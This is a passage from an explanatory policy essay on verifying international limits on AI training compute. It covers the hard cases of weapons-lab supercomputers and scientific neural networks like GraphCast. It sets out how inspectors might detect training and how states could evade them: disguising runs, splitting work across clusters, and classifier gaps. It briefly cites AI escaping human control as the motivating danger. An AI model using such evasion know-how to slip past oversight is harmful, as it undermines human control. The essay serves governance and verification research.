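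Baker and colleagues propose to detect unexplained capacity by comparing the operations in declared jobs with what the hardware could have done. This works fairly well for AI training, which commonly reaches about half of a chip's peak speed. Simulations have no typical share, because dense codes use far more of the peak than sparse ones, so a verifier would need a separate estimate for each program. The point about simulations is an inference from the benchmarks, because the proposal deals mainly with AI.

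A quota would also require counting training operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations and that manufacturers could add a licensed maximum. But it cites an assessment that such on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes. If a job combines physics simulation with a surrogate model, a total count would not show how many operations went into training.

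Honest laboratories would mostly lose time and privacy to verification. For work that isn't sensitive, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could look at everything. Companies and scientists with unpublished results might prefer confidential computing, in which hardware confirms selected facts about a program while keeping the rest secret. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could prove such facts to a regulator without handing over code or data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns in *Verification of Frontier AI* that some states could probably defeat this protection.

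### A weather network at the threshold

Even a complete and honest log would not settle how to treat scientific neural networks, which are both science and AI training. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts the world's weather ten days ahead. Its developers trained it for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip has a peak of 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the most that the run could have used is

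32 × 275 × 10¹² × 2.4 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²² operations.

At 40 percent of peak, the total is about 8.5 × 10²¹, just below the draft's approval threshold of 10²². At 47 percent it would reach the threshold, so an inspector would have to check how efficiently the chips had run. Under the draft's counting rule, the same training in FP32 would presumably total 1.7 × 10²².

If a weather service trained a successor with twice as many grid points in each horizontal direction, the new model would have four times as many points and need at least 3.4 × 10²² operations. That is well above the threshold, so the service would have to submit its code and data for approval.

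Weather models should be easy for inspectors to assess. GraphCast, for example, has about 37 million weights, around a hundredth as many as the language model that Geiping's team trained on Frontier. It takes in values such as temperature and wind and can only output the same kinds of values. An agreement could presume approval for networks trained entirely on physical measurements and simulations, and inspectors could check the training data, which for weather are mostly public.

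Such a rule would not settle harder cases. Neural networks trained on biological data also learn from science, but the 2023 US executive order treated them more strictly than other models. A language model trained on physics papers serves science but can also write code. Drafters would have to judge what each network can do, because its users' profession does not reliably indicate this.

New training methods would also cause problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers submit the code of training runs on monitored clusters so that inspectors can look for novel AI methods. A weather team that found a way to train its network with much less compute could fail this review even if its data were harmless, because the method might also help train language models.

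One suggestion by Baker and colleagues would make such cases more common. They point out that an operator could replace a non-AI program with a neural network that does the same task, because verifiers will have better tools for checking AI. This is practical for some forecasts, but laboratories could not replace all their full simulations, because they need them to produce training data and to check results outside the range of those data.

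### Exempting whatever does not look like AI

Under the last type of exemption, inspectors would monitor every machine but act only when its power use, memory traffic or other readings looked like those of AI work. They would need trusted sensors but not routine access to code. If the method worked, it would barely disrupt laboratories that followed the agreement.

Current classifiers are not accurate enough for the draft's limit. Even if inspectors could identify 98 percent of El Capitan's work with certainty, the other 2 percent would be enough for 11 runs a year of 10²⁴ operations each. Inspectors could presume that unidentified work was AI and investigate many legitimate simulations, or presume that it was science and miss some AI training. Emulated double precision could make more of the work hard to identify.

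States could also disguise their training. Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily tolerate a 20 percent slowdown in training to make it look like something else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to resist such disguises as an unsolved problem and adds that users might split their work among several accounts or clusters.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in combining measurement with temporary access. An inspector would read a program's code once while recording the chip's power use, then leave and compare later readings with the recording. Kimpson's experiment supports the idea, though only for a small language model.

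### Why weapons states would refuse inspectors

These checks are hardest to apply to a classified machine such as El Capitan, because its programs and input data describe how warheads work. Scher and colleagues note that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government releases them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states make such weapons. Showing a weapons code to an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons could therefore break both US law and the treaty.

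Records without any code could still be sensitive. A sudden increase in large runs might suggest that a laboratory had found a fault in a warhead. In the Supercloud study, sensor readings were enough to distinguish related neural networks, so they might also distinguish a known type of weapons calculation from a new one. Nobody has tested this in public. A laboratory would also worry that inspectors or their equipment could plant something in the machine.

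Nuclear-armed states have accepted inspectors near other secrets. Baker describes how hosts escorted inspectors and examined their equipment on arrival. During missile inspections, hosts put flexible covers over the part that carries the warhead. The IAEA reported no substantiated case in which its inspectors had disclosed confidential safeguards information. These arrangements worked partly because inspectors mainly had to count or measure objects. They could check the number of warheads on a missile without learning how a warhead worked. Counting El Capitan's chips is just as easy, but the count doesn't show whether the chips are training a model.

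The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues base their short-notice inspections, also protects hosts through managed access, which lets them cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. Inspectors can then look for chemicals in a building that contains other secrets, but logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of inspecting a supercomputer.

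An information barrier, a device that measures something secret and reports only yes or no, comes closer to what an AI inspector would need. For example, it could report whether a sealed container holds more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such devices between 1996 and 2002 and demonstrated a prototype, but they never put the system into routine use. One difficulty was that the host has to be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure the host hasn't rigged it.

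For El Capitan, a similar device could take in power and network readings and report only whether it had detected training. It would need a reliable classifier, and developers without access to weapons codes could not train one on recordings of them. They could instead use unclassified programs on Tuolumne, which has the same chips, perhaps starting with Livermore's public simulations of shocked tin. They would have to assume that the classified programs behave similarly. No source reports such an experiment.

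The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together, as a way to verify sensitive computing without exposing national secrets. A company might send its AI model to one, but a weapons laboratory would be very unlikely to send a warhead code to a building its rivals had helped build.

### Reciprocal exemptions and separate machines

The United States and China could agree to exempt one weapons computer each from inspection, with both computers the same size. Neither would gain an advantage on paper, and both could protect their secrets. This would help if each side mainly feared falling behind the other, but much less if the danger came from AI that escaped human control, because either machine could produce it. Scher and colleagues see loss of control as the danger and want to prevent even a single case.

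Other nuclear powers would probably ask for the same treatment. Nine exempt machines of El Capitan's size would together have about 400,000 chips, or 2 percent of the estimated world total, and could perform 5 × 10²⁷ operations a year. States without nuclear weapons might object that the agreement gave the nuclear powers a second privilege.

Baker writes that non-nuclear states feared that safeguards inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and that the nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. As a similar, partial solution, the United States could open Frontier, Lux and Tuolumne to the same checks as every other large machine and ask for special treatment only for its classified computers.

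If classified work stays on separate machines, as it already does in the United States, the parties can also cap the size of the exempt machines. A machine could safely go uninspected if it took a full year to reach the training limit. For a limit of 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent efficiency, the machine could have about 81 of El Capitan's chips, or 20 nodes, with an FP64 peak of 10 petaflop/s. Titan had 27 petaflop/s in 2012, so no weapons laboratory would accept such a cap. With a limit of 10²⁶, the exempt machine could have about 8,000 chips, nearly a fifth of El Capitan.

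A larger classified machine would need checks that don't reveal its programs. Inspectors could count chips at the entrance, seal the building's outside network connections and confirm that the low-precision formats were disabled. On El Capitan, these steps would lengthen the 16-hour run to about five days. They would also slow the neural networks that Livermore now uses inside its simulations and make it harder to train AI assistants on classified data. The laboratory would therefore have to give up some AI work to keep its simulations private.

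Baker and colleagues also propose interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, which need no access to the machine and could begin sooner than most technical methods. A large AI project usually involves hundreds of people, any of whom might report it. Employees at a weapons laboratory have security clearances and could be prosecuted for talking to a foreign inspector, so an agreement would need to give them a lawful way to report prohibited AI training without describing the laboratory's weapons work.
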